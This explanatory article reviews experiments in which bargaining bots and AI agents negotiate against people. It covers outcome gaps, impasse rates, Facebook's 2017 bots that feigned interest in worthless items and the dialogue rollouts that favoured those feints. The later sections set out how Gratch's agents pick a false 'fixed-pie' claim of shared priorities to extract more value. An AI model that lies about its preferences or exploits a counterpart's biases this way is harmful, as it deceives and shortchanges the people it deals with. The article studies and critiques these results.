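# Do AI Negotiators Outperform and Exploit People? Evidence from Human-Agent Bargaining Experiments

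## How bargaining experiments score people against machines

In a negotiation, parties with partly conflicting interests look for an agreement that each prefers to having none. Economists and psychologists have long studied negotiation in the laboratory, usually by giving two volunteers something to divide and recording what they agree on. Since the mid-2010s, and earlier in a few laboratories, researchers have replaced one volunteer with an agent (many papers call it a bot), which is software that makes offers and sends messages. Some agents follow hand-written rules, some learned from transcripts of human bargaining, and most recent ones run on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

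Three claims about these experiments need separate evidence: that an agent got more than a person, that it did so by deceiving the person, and that the person did worse than they would have against another human. Writers often conflate these claims, but an agent can get more than a person without deceiving them or leaving them worse off than a human opponent would have.

### The usual set-up

Experimenters give each party a private list of values, so neither knows what a deal is worth to the other. The parties then bargain until they agree or run out of time. A typical recent example is *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark adapted from business-school exercises. Two parties exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds, and if they reach no deal, each receives a fallback payoff that the other never sees. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), whose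 bot became known for feigning interest in items it did not want, had two parties divide a handful of books, hats and balls. The whole pile was worth ten points to each party, but they valued the items differently, and both scored zero if they failed to agree.

Most older agents did not use free text. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) surveyed the agents that Kraus and her collaborators had built, many of which bargained through menus or a restricted set of phrases. When the group gave one of its successful menu-based agents a module for reading chat messages and changed nothing else, the agent scored poorly. People in a chat settle one issue at a time, but the agent kept proposing complete packages.

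Suppose a woman selling her bicycle has an offer of 100 dollars from a dealer, and a student who wants to buy it can get the same model from a shop for 160. The dealer's offer and the shop's price are their BATNAs (best alternatives to a negotiated agreement), meaning what each gets if the talks fail. If they agree on 145 dollars, the seller's surplus, or what the deal gives her above her BATNA, is 45 dollars, and the student's is 15. The two surpluses add up to the pie, 60 dollars. Each side's fraction of the pie is its pie share, here 75 per cent for the seller and 25 for the student. If they reach an impasse, meaning no deal, both fall back on their BATNAs and both surpluses are zero.

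So far this is single-issue bargaining, because only the price is open. Any price between 100 and 160 dollars leaves the pie at 60, so each dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses. Now suppose they also bargain over the handover date, and an extra week of riding is worth 5 dollars to the seller and 20 to the student. If she hands the bicycle over today for 155 dollars, her surplus is 50 and his is 25. Both have gained because the pie has grown to 75. Multi-issue bargaining, in which the parties negotiate several terms that they value differently, allows trades of this kind.

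The deal at 145 dollars was therefore not Pareto-optimal. A deal is Pareto-optimal if no change can make one party better off without making the other worse off, as is the case at 155 dollars today. The seller's pie share fell from 75 to 67 per cent even though her surplus rose, because pie share measures how the parties divided the surplus they created, not how much each of them gained.

### How a bot can beat people and still do badly

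The most quoted number in this literature is the outcome gap, the difference between the agent's and the person's average result in the same negotiations. It can mislead badly. In an invented example, two bots each bargain 100 times with people over ten points, and both sides get zero if they fail to agree. The first bot always settles for an even split. The second demands seven points, and people accept 60 times out of 100. The second bot has a gap of 2.4 points and the first has none, but the second averages only 4.2 points to the first's 5.

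| | Deals in 100 talks | Average over all talks (bot, people) | Average over agreed deals only (bot, people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild bot | 100 | 5.0, 5.0 | 5.0, 5.0 |
| Tough bot | 60 | 4.2, 1.8 | 7.0, 3.0 |

The tough bot outscores its human opponents by 2.4 points, but its owner would have earned more by sending the mild bot, which does not outscore people. The 40 failed talks lost the bargainers 400 points.

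If a bot demands *d* of the ten points and people accept in a fraction *a* of its talks, the bot earns *a* × *d* on average and the people earn *a* × (10 − *d*). The outcome gap is then *a* × (2*d* − 10), which is above zero for every demand above five, however rarely people accept. A bot that demands seven and gets a deal in one talk out of ten still outscores people by 0.7 to 0.3. To earn more than the even split, it needs deals in more than five talks out of seven, about 71 per cent. An outcome gap therefore means little without the impasse rate and what a milder agent would have earned.

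Scoring only agreed deals makes the tough bot look even better, because every person who refused it drops out of the average. Pie shares always leave out impasses, since without a deal there is no pie to share. Zhu and colleagues compute the shares in their price-bargaining exercise with students from agreed deals alone, which makes little difference there because 82 of the 89 sessions ended in a deal. The effect is much larger when more talks end in impasse. Lewis and colleagues report both figures, and their toughest bot averaged 8.0 points over agreed deals with people but 4.6 over all talks.

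Researchers have to decide what counts as an impasse. In the human tests for *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023), people chatted with an agent and then entered the deal they thought they had made. In nearly 30 per cent of cases their entry and the agent's did not match, mostly because one of the two had made an error. Under the rules of *Deal or No Deal?*, both sides score zero when their entries don't match, just as they do when they fail to agree.

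Some real agents in Kraus's survey resembled the tough bot. They played an equilibrium strategy, the one that game theory prescribes when each side plays its best reply to the other. In a simulated fishing dispute between Canada and Spain, one such agent never moved from its position. The people facing it grew frustrated, and talks often ended without a deal. Kraus's group fixed this problem with rules of thumb that let the agent accept offers within a margin below its target and had it open with an offer that left room to concede.

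### Three comparisons and what each can prove

The outcome gap compares an agent's result with its human partner's. It shows who came out ahead in those talks, but not who was more skilled, because the two sides of a negotiation rarely have equal positions. Zhu and colleagues' fitted estimates for one of the price exercises they used to rank language models imply that one role takes about 60 per cent of the pie when both agents are equally skilled. A study that always gave the agent that role would report a sizeable lead even if the agent were only as skilled as its human partners.

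A second design compares an agent with people in the same role, for example by having both bargain as buyers against separate groups of human sellers. Someone deciding whether to let software bargain for them needs this evidence. Kraus describes such a test for a game in which players could reveal private information before they bargained. An equilibrium agent earned less against people than people earned against each other, partly because people rejected most of its selfish last-round offers. A different agent, which predicted human responses from data, earned more than the people did.

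An agent's lead over people is also often statistically significant in only one role. The repaired agent for the fishing dispute scored higher than people in both roles, but the difference was significant in only one. The same was true of a later agent in two other scenarios. Its lead was significant when it played England but not Zimbabwe in talks over a tobacco treaty, and only when it played the candidate in a job negotiation.

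To tell whether a person lost anything by facing a machine, researchers have to compare what humans earn in human pairs and in mixed pairs on the same exercise. Neither of the earlier comparisons does this. In the bicycle example, the student ends with a surplus of 15 dollars against a human seller who never thinks of the handover date. Against an agent that spots the trade, he ends with 25 dollars and the agent gets 50. The agent gets twice as much as he does, but he is still 10 dollars better off than he was with the human seller.

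Something like this may have happened in the fishing dispute. Kraus reports that the two sides' combined score was significantly higher when the agent took part than when two humans played, because the agent always proposed Pareto-optimal deals and people often settled for worse ones. The combined score doesn't measure how the two sides divided the extra, though. When the group compared two of its chat agents, the newer one earned more in less time, but the people facing it earned less than those facing the older one, so part of its gain came from them.

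Many studies have no human pairs for comparison, or none that did the same exercise. Zhu and colleagues recorded 23 pairs of students bargaining with each other, but in a different exercise from the ones in which students faced OpenAI's GPT-5. Their data can show how students fared against the model, but not whether the same students would have done better against a classmate.

Some researchers don't compare agents with people at all. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) scores agents in supply-chain bargaining against a theoretical equilibrium, because a firm cares whether its agent advances its interests, not whether it behaves like a person. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) shows how these two standards can conflict. Its human negotiators settled at $230,000, the midpoint of the range in which a deal was possible, while the buyers run by language models opened at $225,000, the lowest price the seller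 could accept. The paper treats this difference from human behavior as a failure to judge the bargaining range, but a buyer who pays the seller's minimum captures all the gains from the deal. Two of the models drifted to that price whichever side they played, although it is the best price in the range for a buyer and the worst for a seller.

### Telling hard bargaining from exploitation

Suppose the bicycle sells for 155 dollars. The seller may have named that price, refused to lower it and kept quiet about the dealer's 100. This is hard bargaining, which means gaining through firmness, patience or silence about one's own limits, without creating false beliefs. Or she may have invented a rival buyer who had offered 155. This is exploitation, which means gaining by creating a false belief in the other party or by using a known bias in their judgement, such as the common assumption that the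 other side wants the same things they do. The price is the same in both cases, so none of the three comparisons can distinguish them.

Transcripts help researchers detect lies if they also know each side's private values and can check its statements against them. Zhu and colleagues automate this check by giving a language model the transcript and both sides' instructions and asking it to list the lies. Their definition covers invented facts, false claims about a party's own fallback or limits, and false statements of the rules, but not opinions, preferences or vague phrases such as "budget is tight". This definition is defensible, but it leaves out a good deal. For example, an agent that pretends to want an item so that it can "give it up" later may pass as honest, because what it misstated was a preference.

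The count of lies is also noisy. Eight candidate judge models agreed only weakly with each other, at 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The team chose the model whose counts correlated best with those of two human annotators, at 0.755 over 96 transcripts. The two annotators' counts correlated with each other at 0.64.

A false statement counts as exploitation only if it worked. To show that it did, researchers would have to ask people what they believed about the other side's wishes and limits, then check whether those beliefs changed after the false claim and whether a concession followed. Better still, they could randomly assign people to two versions of the same agent, one free to make false claims and one that cannot. The difference in people's surplus would show how much they lost because of the deceit.

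Impasses and long talks can help show whether an agent gets its lead by bargaining hard or by lying. People notice when an agent won't concede, and they resist. Lewis and colleagues found that people often took zero points rather than give in to an unyielding bot, and in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, conversations with selfish agents ran longer than those with fair ones. A lie that people believe doesn't provoke this resistance. So an agent whose lead comes with long talks and many walkouts is probably bargaining hard, while a lead without them is a reason to check the messages for deception.

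An agent could also outscore people through arithmetic alone, without lying or being especially stubborn. Kraus explains that one of her agents outscored people because it evaluated each offer by its points and the cost of delay, whereas people seemed to give more weight to an offer's content than to its value.

### Who was bargaining, and under what conditions

Whether people believe they are facing a machine can change the result. Lewis and colleagues told their participants that they were talking to other humans, and few seemed to notice otherwise. The students in *PieArena* knew they were facing an AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested the effect of the label alone with 2,234 participants. Groups of three divided 12 points per round, and any two players could close a deal without the third. The screen marked each opponent as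 "Human" or "AI", though every player was human. In mixed groups, players labelled "AI" earned about 18 per cent less per round.

Players labelled as AI were left out of the final deal somewhat more often, but about 71 per cent of their shortfall came from worse terms in deals that did include them. An agent avoids this penalty when people don't know it is an AI, so its results may not carry over to settings where this must be disclosed.

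The rule for paying people also matters, more than the amount. *Deal or No Deal?* paid 15 cents per dialogue, plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximal score. The contract-bargaining experiment in *Prosocial or Selfish?* (2018) told 38 people to maximise their own scores but rewarded them for each game in which they outscored the agent. That rule rewards a deal at 3 points to 2 but not one at 6 to 7, so sensible players may well turn down the deal that gives them more points. The *PieArena* students could win a 200-dollar lottery prize for completing a deal, which rewards accepting almost any terms. Zhu and colleagues reply that course credit and individual feedback also pushed students to do well, and they cite a 1999 review by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth, which found that the size of payments made little difference to average behaviour in bargaining experiments.

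Experiments need to rotate both the roles and who speaks first. Among the language models in *PieArena*'s price exercise, the side that opened did slightly worse. In the students' price exercise, the researchers randomised who spoke first, but the students were always the sellers and GPT-5 was always the buyer. In the job exercise, they randomised both the roles and who spoke first.

Finally, the experiments differ in which people the agents beat. The 38 players in *Prosocial or Selfish?* were the researchers' colleagues, and each played three rounds against each of five agents, which gave them a chance to learn how an agent played. The participants in *Deal or No Deal?* were online workers paid cents for a short task. The *PieArena* students had just finished a negotiation course, and Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which professional negotiators did not significantly outperform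 students with such training. A win over these students is harder to dismiss than a win over the online workers.

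## The Facebook bot that feigned interest in items it did not want

The best-known case of a bot bluffing people in a negotiation comes from Facebook's AI laboratory. In 2017 Lewis and colleagues reported that bots they had trained to bargain in English sometimes feigned interest in items that were worth nothing to them, then gave those items up as if making a sacrifice. The press picked up on the tactic, as in Axios' *Facebook unveils a chatbot that can bluff and negotiate*. The experiment is good evidence that a bot can learn to feign interest without anyone programming it to, but much weaker evidence that people lost anything by it. Only one of the four bots outscored people, and it did so because people earned less against it, since it earned no more than the overly compliant bot it was meant to improve on.

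### Books, hats and balls

The players divided a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls, worth ten points in total to each player. A program drew their private values at random, but made sure every item was worth something to at least one player and some items were worth something to both. The players could therefore never both score ten, but they could often both do well, because a hat might be worth five points to one and two to the other.

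After ten turns, the players could stop without a deal. A failed negotiation scored zero, so a player's surplus in this game is the number of points they scored.

Lewis and colleagues recorded 5,808 of these games between workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. The games covered 2,236 combinations of items and values, and the team held back 252 of these to test the bots on combinations that were not in their training data. Conversations averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each. The players reached a deal in 80.1 per cent of games and averaged 6.0 points, and 76.9 per cent of their deals were Pareto-optimal.

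### How the bots learned to bargain

The first bot only imitated people. Lewis and colleagues turned each recorded game into two training examples, one from each player's side, with each message marked as written or read by that player. A neural network learned to predict the next word from the player's values and the conversation so far, and to predict the final division. The bot wrote messages by sampling likely words.

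It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. Lewis's slides for a talk on the work, *Deal of No Deal?*, illustrate the problem with a player who says they will take everything and a bot that replies, "Sounds good to me!"

The team tried two ways of making the bot pursue points, and tested them separately and together. One was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the results it gets. They made two copies of the imitation bot and had them bargain with each other 4,086 times. They kept one copy fixed and updated the other after each negotiation, making it more likely to use words from its high-scoring negotiations and less likely to use words from its low-scoring ones.

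The size of the change for each word depended on (*r* − *μ*) × 0.95^*k*, where *r* is the bot's score in that game, *μ* is its average score so far and *k* is the number of words between that word and the end of the talk. If the average is 6 and the bot scores 10, the last word gets a weight of 4, while a word forty words earlier gets about 0.5. An opening bid therefore gets much less credit than the closing messages.

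The practice partner had to stay frozen because the bots drifted away from English when both copies kept learning. The slides include strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". As a further safeguard, after every four updates from this practice, the team ran an ordinary imitation update on the human games.

The other method, dialogue rollouts, changes how the bot chooses each message and involves no extra training. At each turn, the bot drafts ten candidate messages. For each candidate, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, writing both sides' words, which it can do because the network learned to predict both players. It then works out the division each simulated conversation would end in and how many points that division would bring, scaling the points down if the two players might enter different deals. The bot sends the candidate with the highest average.

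In an example from Lewis's slides, the other player offers the bot one book and wants to keep the rest. If the bot accepts, it gets 2 points in both simulated endings. If it refuses and demands all three hats, it gets 9 points in one simulated ending, where the other player gives in, and 6 in the other, where the other player offers two hats. Refusing averages 7.5 points against 2 for accepting, so the bot refuses. An imitation bot would often have accepted. Lewis and colleagues point out that this is partly because there are few ways to write "yes" and many ways to write a counter-offer, so each particular counter-offer is less likely than a plain acceptance.

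### Why chasing points can favour a false claim

Lewis and colleagues judged that the people in their data were generally honest, so the imitation model gave deceptive messages a low probability. With rollouts, the bot still uses that model to draft candidate messages, but it chooses between them based on the points each earns in simulation.

Suppose one in twenty of the messages the model might draft at some point in a negotiation is a feint. The imitation bot would then send a feint 5 per cent of the time. If the bot instead drafts ten candidates, the chance that at least one is a feint is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent, and the choice among those candidates doesn't depend on how rare each one is.

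A feint also has a fair chance of being chosen. Suppose, as an invented example, that a bot scores five points for each of two hats and nothing for any other item. If it asks only for the hats, the partner sometimes wants one too, and the bot scores 10, 10, 5, 5 and 5 in five simulated endings, an average of 7. If it asks for the hats and four worthless books, then drops the books when the partner objects, it scores 10 in four endings and gets no deal in the fifth, an average of 8. The bot therefore chooses the feint. The calculation ignores whether the bot wanted the books, because the score depends only on who ends up with which items.

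The result also depends on how the simulated partner reacts, and that partner was the imitation model itself, which rarely refused anything. If two of the five partners had walked out in response to the greedy opening, the feint would have averaged 6 and the honest request would have scored higher.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive", and noted that deceit is a complex skill that requires a hypothesis about what someone else believes. Their training method gives no direct evidence that the agents formed such hypotheses. It rewarded word sequences that preceded good deals, and a bot can learn those without keeping any record of what the other player thinks. Alex Rudnicky, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies communication between people and robots, told Axios that the result showed a system could work through complex human behaviours "without having to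 truly understand what the complication is about". The other player gets the same false impression whether or not the bot modelled their beliefs.

It is less clear how far the bots discovered the tactic for themselves. In their announcement on Facebook's engineering blog, Lewis and colleagues said that nobody had programmed the feints and that the bot had discovered them in trying to reach its goals. They also called feigned interest a tactic "that people use regularly". If the workers in the training games used it regularly, the imitation model could have copied it from them, with reinforcement learning and rollouts only making it more frequent. If the workers were generally honest, as the paper reports, discovery is the better description. A count of feints in the human games would settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

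### The published feint, move by move

The example in the paper involves four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth five points to the bot, and the books and the ball were worth nothing to it. Each book was worth one point, each hat two points and the ball two points to the person.

The bot opened by offering the person the ball in exchange for everything else, which would have given the bot 10 points and the person 2. The person refused, writing that the ball would not give them anything, although it was worth 2 points to them. The bot then said that it needed the hats and that the person could have the rest. The person agreed and got four books and the ball, for 6 points. The bot got both hats and the maximum of 10 points.

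| Division | Bot | Person |
|---|---|---|
| The bot's opening demand: the person gets only the ball | 10 | 2 |
| The deal they made: the bot gets both hats | 10 | 6 |
| One hat each, and the person gets the books and the ball | 5 | 8 |
| The person gets everything | 0 | 10 |

The bot lost no points by giving up the books, but this looked like a four-point concession because the books were worth four points to the person.

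A person who knew the bot's values would have seen that only the hats were worth anything to it, and could have demanded one in return for a deal. The person would then have scored 8 points, two more than they did, and the bot would have scored 5, which was still better than no deal. But the bot could have refused, and the person also stood to lose everything, so knowing the bot's values would have improved their position without guaranteeing the extra hat.

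The effect of the feint itself is less clear. If the bot had opened with the honest request it ended on, both hats for itself and the rest for the person, the person would have faced the same choice between 6 points and more haggling, and might have accepted straight away. The greedy opening could have helped the bot by making 6 points look generous next to 2, and by hiding that the bot had no use for the books, which an honest opening would have hinted at. Both effects are plausible, but nobody asked the person what they believed or why they accepted.

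The deal was also decent by the standards of the game, since the person's 6 points match the average that people earned against each other. The two scores add up to 16, the largest pie available with these values, and the person's pie share was 37.5 per cent.

Explanations that credit the bot's feigned interest for its result are hard to trust, because in another of the paper's dialogues a bot got exactly the same result without feigning interest.

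The pool there held one book, one hat and three balls. The book was worth six points to the bot, the hat four and the balls nothing, and the bot truthfully offered all the balls in exchange for the book and the hat. The person wanted the book and offered everything else. The bot replied "Ok" but repeated its original demand. The person checked that they would get all three balls, and accepted. The bot's hard bargaining again earned it 10 points to the person's 6. This person too could have done better by holding out for the book and the balls, which would have given them 9 points and the bot 4.

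Lewis and colleagues' strongest bot often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which was a little misleading and frustrated people. Their explanation is that people usually say such words at the end of a negotiation, when their partner rarely keeps haggling. In the simulations, putting the words before a demand therefore seemed to make the partner more likely to accept it.

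### The scores against people

Lewis and colleagues tested four bots with Mechanical Turk workers, using the combinations of items and values they had held back.

| Bot | Average over all talks (bot, people) | Average over agreed deals only (bot, people) | Talks that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7, 5.8 | 6.2, 7.6 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 4.3, 5.0 | 6.4, 7.5 | 67.3% |
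| With rollouts | 5.2, 5.4 | 7.1, 7.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 4.6, 4.2 | 8.0, 7.1 | 57.2% |

Only the bot with both methods outscored people, averaging 4.6 points to their 4.2. The imitation bot averaged 4.7 to people's 5.8. The 1.5-point swing in the gap came entirely from people's lower scores, since the bot's own average also fell slightly.

Anyone using one of these bots to bargain for them would have done best with the one that used rollouts alone. It earned 5.2 points per talk, slightly less than its human partners. The toughest bot earned 8.0 points per deal, but it reached deals in only 57.2 per cent of its talks and needed 65 per cent to match the rollouts-only bot.

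Human pairs averaged 6.0 points. The paper doesn't state whether this figure counts failed talks as zero, but it almost certainly does. Dividing it by the 80.1 per cent of games that ended in a deal gives about 7.5 points per deal, in line with the 7.1 to 7.6 that people got in their deals with the bots.

On that reading, people scored 1.8 points lower against the toughest bot than against each other. Most of this loss came from failed talks. If people had closed as many deals with the bot as human pairs did, and still earned 7.1 points per deal, they would have averaged 5.7. Worse terms therefore account for about 0.3 points of the loss and missing deals for about 1.5. This split is rough because the bot may have offered its worst terms in the talks that failed.

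In the same comparison, the bot averaged 4.6 points and human players averaged 6.0. In the blog post, Lewis and colleagues said that their best bot "matched" human negotiators, explaining that it got better deals about as often as worse ones. This fairly describes the outcome gap, but not how well the bot would serve someone who sent it to negotiate.

The paper does not report how many negotiations each average is based on, or whether the 0.4-point lead is statistically significant. *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, which repeated the experiment with about 100 people per bot, had standard errors of 0.3 to 0.4 points on its averages. If the 2017 samples were similar in size, the lead could easily be noise. The drop in the number of deals is much larger, and later experiments found it again.

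The human games are also an imperfect baseline because workers played them earlier, to produce training data, and mostly with different combinations of items and values.

### How much of this was deception?

Lewis and colleagues reported "numerous" cases of feigned interest. They did not count them, say which of the bots produced them, or compare scores in negotiations with and without it. Lewis's slides give a second example under the heading "Models apparently deliberately deceptive". In it, a player bargains over hats although a single other item is worth all ten points. The two examples establish that the behaviour occurred, but not how many points it earned.

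The toughest bot's advantage in agreed deals, 8.0 points to 7.1, has several possible sources. It planned ahead, held out longer (7.2 turns on average against 5.3 for the imitation bot) and reached Pareto-optimal deals more often (82.4 per cent against 66.2). Some of the advantage may also come from which talks ended in a deal, since a bot that refuses to compromise will tend to close deals when the two sides happen to want different things. Feints may have helped too, but the published results don't show how much.

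This gap would be fairly easy to fill. The values in every game are on record, so a program could flag each request for an item worth nothing to the player who asked for it. Lewis and colleagues released their code and the human games, so the same count could be made for people. The flags would show whether bots did this more often than people and whether their partners then accepted less, but they would not prove intent, since a player may ask for everything out of habit.

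The researchers also misled participants by telling them that their partners were human, so the experiment measures how people respond to a stubborn or bluffing partner they believe is human. People who knew they were negotiating with software might distrust its claims more or take its stubbornness less personally.

### Why people walked away

Lewis and colleagues blamed the failed talks largely on the bots' aggression. The bots that pursued points tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. In one dialogue from Lewis's slides, a person says they need at least two balls and the book, but the bot keeps answering that it will take the balls and the hat. The person asks whether the bot is reading what they write, then gives up with "No deal".

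Almost any deal would have brought more points than giving up, but refusing cost the workers little money. Workers in the training games earned a flat fee, with a bonus only for a maximal score. If the tests with bots paid the same way, a worker offered 3 points lost no money by refusing. People bargaining over their own rent or salary might put up with more before walking away.

Some talks failed without anyone walking away. A talk counted as a deal only if both players entered the same division, so a mistake by either player could also make it a failure. The imitation bot gave in easily, yet 23.5 per cent of its talks failed, and aggression can hardly explain those. The failure rate rose to 42.8 per cent with the toughest bot, and that increase is a better guide to the effect of stubbornness than the full 42.8 per cent.

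The bots had learned this behaviour from a partner that tolerated it. Against the frozen imitation model, the toughest bot reached a deal in 94.4 per cent of its talks and won by 8.3 points to 4.2. Repeating a demand worked there because the imitation model gave in after a few rounds. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* traces this to the training data. About 80 per cent of the human games ended in agreement, so a model that imitates them learns to agree even to terrible terms. In one example, the imitation model accepted two books that were worth nothing to it and gave up a hat worth seven points.

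### Separating the strategy from the wording

Lewis and colleagues' bots learned strategy and language together, one word at a time, so a change that made them bargain harder could also damage their English. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) separated the two.

Their bot had three parts. A parser used hand-written rules to reduce each incoming message to a simple move, such as proposing a price of 150 dollars. A manager chose the next move. A generator then found a human-written sentence that suited that move and the conversation, and filled in the details. Reinforcement learning could change only the manager, so the bot's sentences still came from human writing however hard it bargained.

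He and colleagues tried this on the books, hats and balls task and on a new price-bargaining task built from real Craigslist advertisements. They randomly paired each Mechanical Turk worker with a bot or another worker, so human pairs played under the same conditions as mixed pairs, unlike in the 2017 experiment. Afterwards the workers rated how reasonably human their partner's behaviour was, from 1 to 5. The results for books, hats and balls were as follows.

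| Partner | Average points (partner, person) | Talks that ended in a deal | Human-likeness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 5.5, 5.3 | 78% | 4.6 |
| Imitation, word by word | 4.7, 5.0 | 70% | 3.8 |
| Imitation, separate strategy | 5.2, 5.0 | 67% | 3.2 |
| Separate strategy with hand-written rules | 5.2, 5.2 | 72% | 4.2 |
| Trained for points, word by word | 2.9, 1.8 | 33% | 1.7 |
| Trained for points, separate strategy | 3.3, 2.3 | 38% | 2.8 |

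Separating the strategy made the points-trained bot sound more human, raising its rating from 1.7 to 2.8, but did little to reduce its stubbornness. Both points-trained bots outscored their human partners by about a point, but earned far less than any bot that imitated people. Their partners got 1.8 and 2.3 points, while people in human pairs got more than 5.

The word-by-word bot in this table is a weaker version of the 2017 one. To make a like-for-like comparison, He and colleagues left out the rollouts and the imitation updates that had kept its language humanlike. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how the strongest Facebook bot would have done with the same workers.

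The same pattern was even stronger in the Craigslist task, where a buyer and a seller bargained over the price of an item. The seller's target was the public listing price, and the buyer had a private target. He et al. scored each side 1 at its own target, 0 at the midpoint between the two targets and below 0 at any price worse for that side than the midpoint. In one of their dialogues between two people, a television listed at $275 sold for $225 to a buyer with a target of $192. The midpoint was $233.50, so the buyer scored about 0.2 and the seller about −0.2.

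The points-trained bots scored a perfect 1.00 on this scale. Those trained word by word closed 31 per cent of their talks and those with a separate strategy closed 22 per cent, while human pairs closed 91 per cent. The perfect score evidently leaves out failed talks. The bots got their full target price from the few people willing to pay it and made no deal with the rest.

Like Lewis et al., He et al. found that their simulated partner often agreed after a few turns of insistence, whereas people became annoyed with a partner who would not compromise. Adding a small amount of hand-written strategy helped. On Craigslist, the bot with these rules split the difference between the two sides' latest prices. With the books, hats and balls, it kept an estimate of what each item was worth to the other player. When the two disagreed, it gave up the item it valued least relative to the other player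 and took one the other player seemed not to want.

This bot and the people facing it each earned 5.2 points, close to what human pairs earned. It did not need to hide what it wanted. However, He and colleagues measured scores, deals and human-likeness, and did not check whether any of their bots feigned interest in items they did not want.

*Be Selfish, But Wisely* later showed that a bot can learn to compromise without such rules if it practises against a partner that does not give in. Its standard bot was trained with the 2017 reinforcement learning method, without rollouts, and 19.8 per cent of its talks with people ended in a walk-away. A second bot had the same selfish goal, but it practised against the first bot, and any talk that reached 20 messages was scored as a failure. Only 9.7 per cent of its talks with people ended in a walk-away, and people earned 6.18 points against it, compared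 with 4.70 against the standard bot. The second bot earned 5.90 points to the standard bot's 5.58, a difference that was not statistically significant, and unlike the standard bot, it did not outscore the people it bargained with.

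## Agents that claimed to want the same things as the person

The Facebook experiment did not show how much a bot gains by lying about what it wants. Jonathan Gratch's group at the University of Southern California scripted the lie so that they could compare the same offer with and without it. Their agent claimed to share all of the person's priorities, whereas the Facebook bot had pretended to want an item or two. People found an offer fairer when the agent lied than when it told the truth, although they were judging an imagined negotiation with nothing at stake.

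### Why people believe the claim

People often start a negotiation assuming that the other side wants exactly what they want, so that whatever one side gains, the other must lose. This fixed-pie belief is correct when price is the only issue, but it is often wrong when there are several, and people who hold it miss trades that would help both sides.

The belief also makes it easy for a negotiator to lie about having the same priorities as the other side. Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016) call this the fixed-pie lie in *The Misrepresentation Game*. It arouses little suspicion because the listener already expected both sides to want the same things.

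Suppose a person and an agent have to divide four gold bars and four lamps, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Each bar is worth 3 points to the person and each lamp is worth 1. The agent's values are the reverse. If both are honest about what they want, the person takes the gold, the agent takes the lamps, and each scores 12.

Suppose the agent asks what the person wants most, hears that it is gold, and falsely replies that it wants gold most too. After some haggling, it pretends to compromise by accepting the four lamps and one bar, which leaves the person three bars. If its claim were true, its share would be worth 7 points to it, while the person's is worth 9. The person thinks they have scored more, but the agent has actually scored 13.

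| Division | Agent's true score | Person's score | Agent's score if its claim were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes 4 lamps, person takes 4 bars | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Each takes 2 bars and 2 lamps | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Agent takes 4 lamps and 1 bar | 13 | 9 | 7 |
| Agent takes 4 lamps and 2 bars | 14 | 6 | 10 |

When the agent lies, the person gets 3 fewer points than in the honest trade, and the agent gets only 1 more. But the person's 9 points may still be more than they would have gotten against an honest human, because two people who both hold the fixed-pie belief may never look for a trade and instead split everything evenly, for 8 points each.

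The lie also limits what the agent can take. If it asks for a second bar, a person who believes the lie will think the agent is getting 10 points to their 6, and will have good reason to refuse.

The liar can gain much more when the two sides' values differ in other ways. In an example from Gratch and colleagues, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. Each fruit is worth 5 dollars to him, while she only wants apples, which are worth 10 dollars each to her. In the fair deal, she takes two apples, he takes everything else, and each gets 20 dollars' worth. If she claims to like all fruit equally, as he does, she can take all three apples and leave him the oranges. He thinks they each got 15 dollars' worth, but her share is worth 30 dollars to her.

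Gratch and colleagues contrast the fixed-pie lie with the more familiar lie of inventing a better offer from another dealer. A made-up offer can work too, but it often leaves the other party feeling abused and less willing to deal with the liar again. The fixed-pie lie is supposed to avoid this by making the loser feel fairly treated.

### How the agent chooses its false priorities

To find the best lie, Gratch and colleagues modelled each side's preferences as a ranking of the issues. With five issues, a party's top issue is worth 5 points to it, the next 4, and so on down to 1. Getting half of an issue earns half its points.

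For each issue *i*, let *a*ᵢ be the agent's true points, *c*ᵢ the points it claims and *b*ᵢ the person's points. A deal gives the agent a share *x*ᵢ of the issue and the person a share *y*ᵢ. For every ranking it could claim, the agent finds the deal that maximises its claimed score, Σ *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, without letting that score exceed the person's, Σ *b*ᵢ*y*ᵢ, so that the deal would still look fair. It then claims the ranking whose deal gives it the highest true score, Σ *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ.

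In a common type of negotiation, where every issue comes in the same number of units, the agent doesn't need to search for the best lie. Gratch and colleagues cite a proof that the best lie is then to claim the same ranking of issues as the person. They compared this lie with honesty for all 14,400 pairs of rankings that two parties can have over five issues, and lying never left the agent worse off. When the parties could divide each issue freely, lying helped the agent except when the two rankings were identical.

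The agent gains most from this claim when the two sides want opposite things. If both are honest, each takes its two favourite issues and half of the middle one, for 10.5 points. If the agent copies the person's ranking instead, the person will accept 7.5 points, half of what looks like a fixed total of 15. The agent can provide those 7.5 points by giving up only 2.25 of its own. It hands over the person's favourite issue, worth 5 points to the person and 1 to the agent, and five-eighths of the next one, worth 2.5 to the person and 1.25 to the agent. The agent keeps 12.75 points.

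For this to work, the agent has to know the person's ranking, so it has to ask. People tend to share their preferences only with a partner who shares theirs too. The agent therefore asks simple comparison questions, such as whether the person likes apples better than oranges, and after each answer says it has the same preference.

An agent that falsely claims to love apples before it knows the person's preferences may find that the person also likes apples least. It must then either accept apples it doesn't want or admit that it lied.

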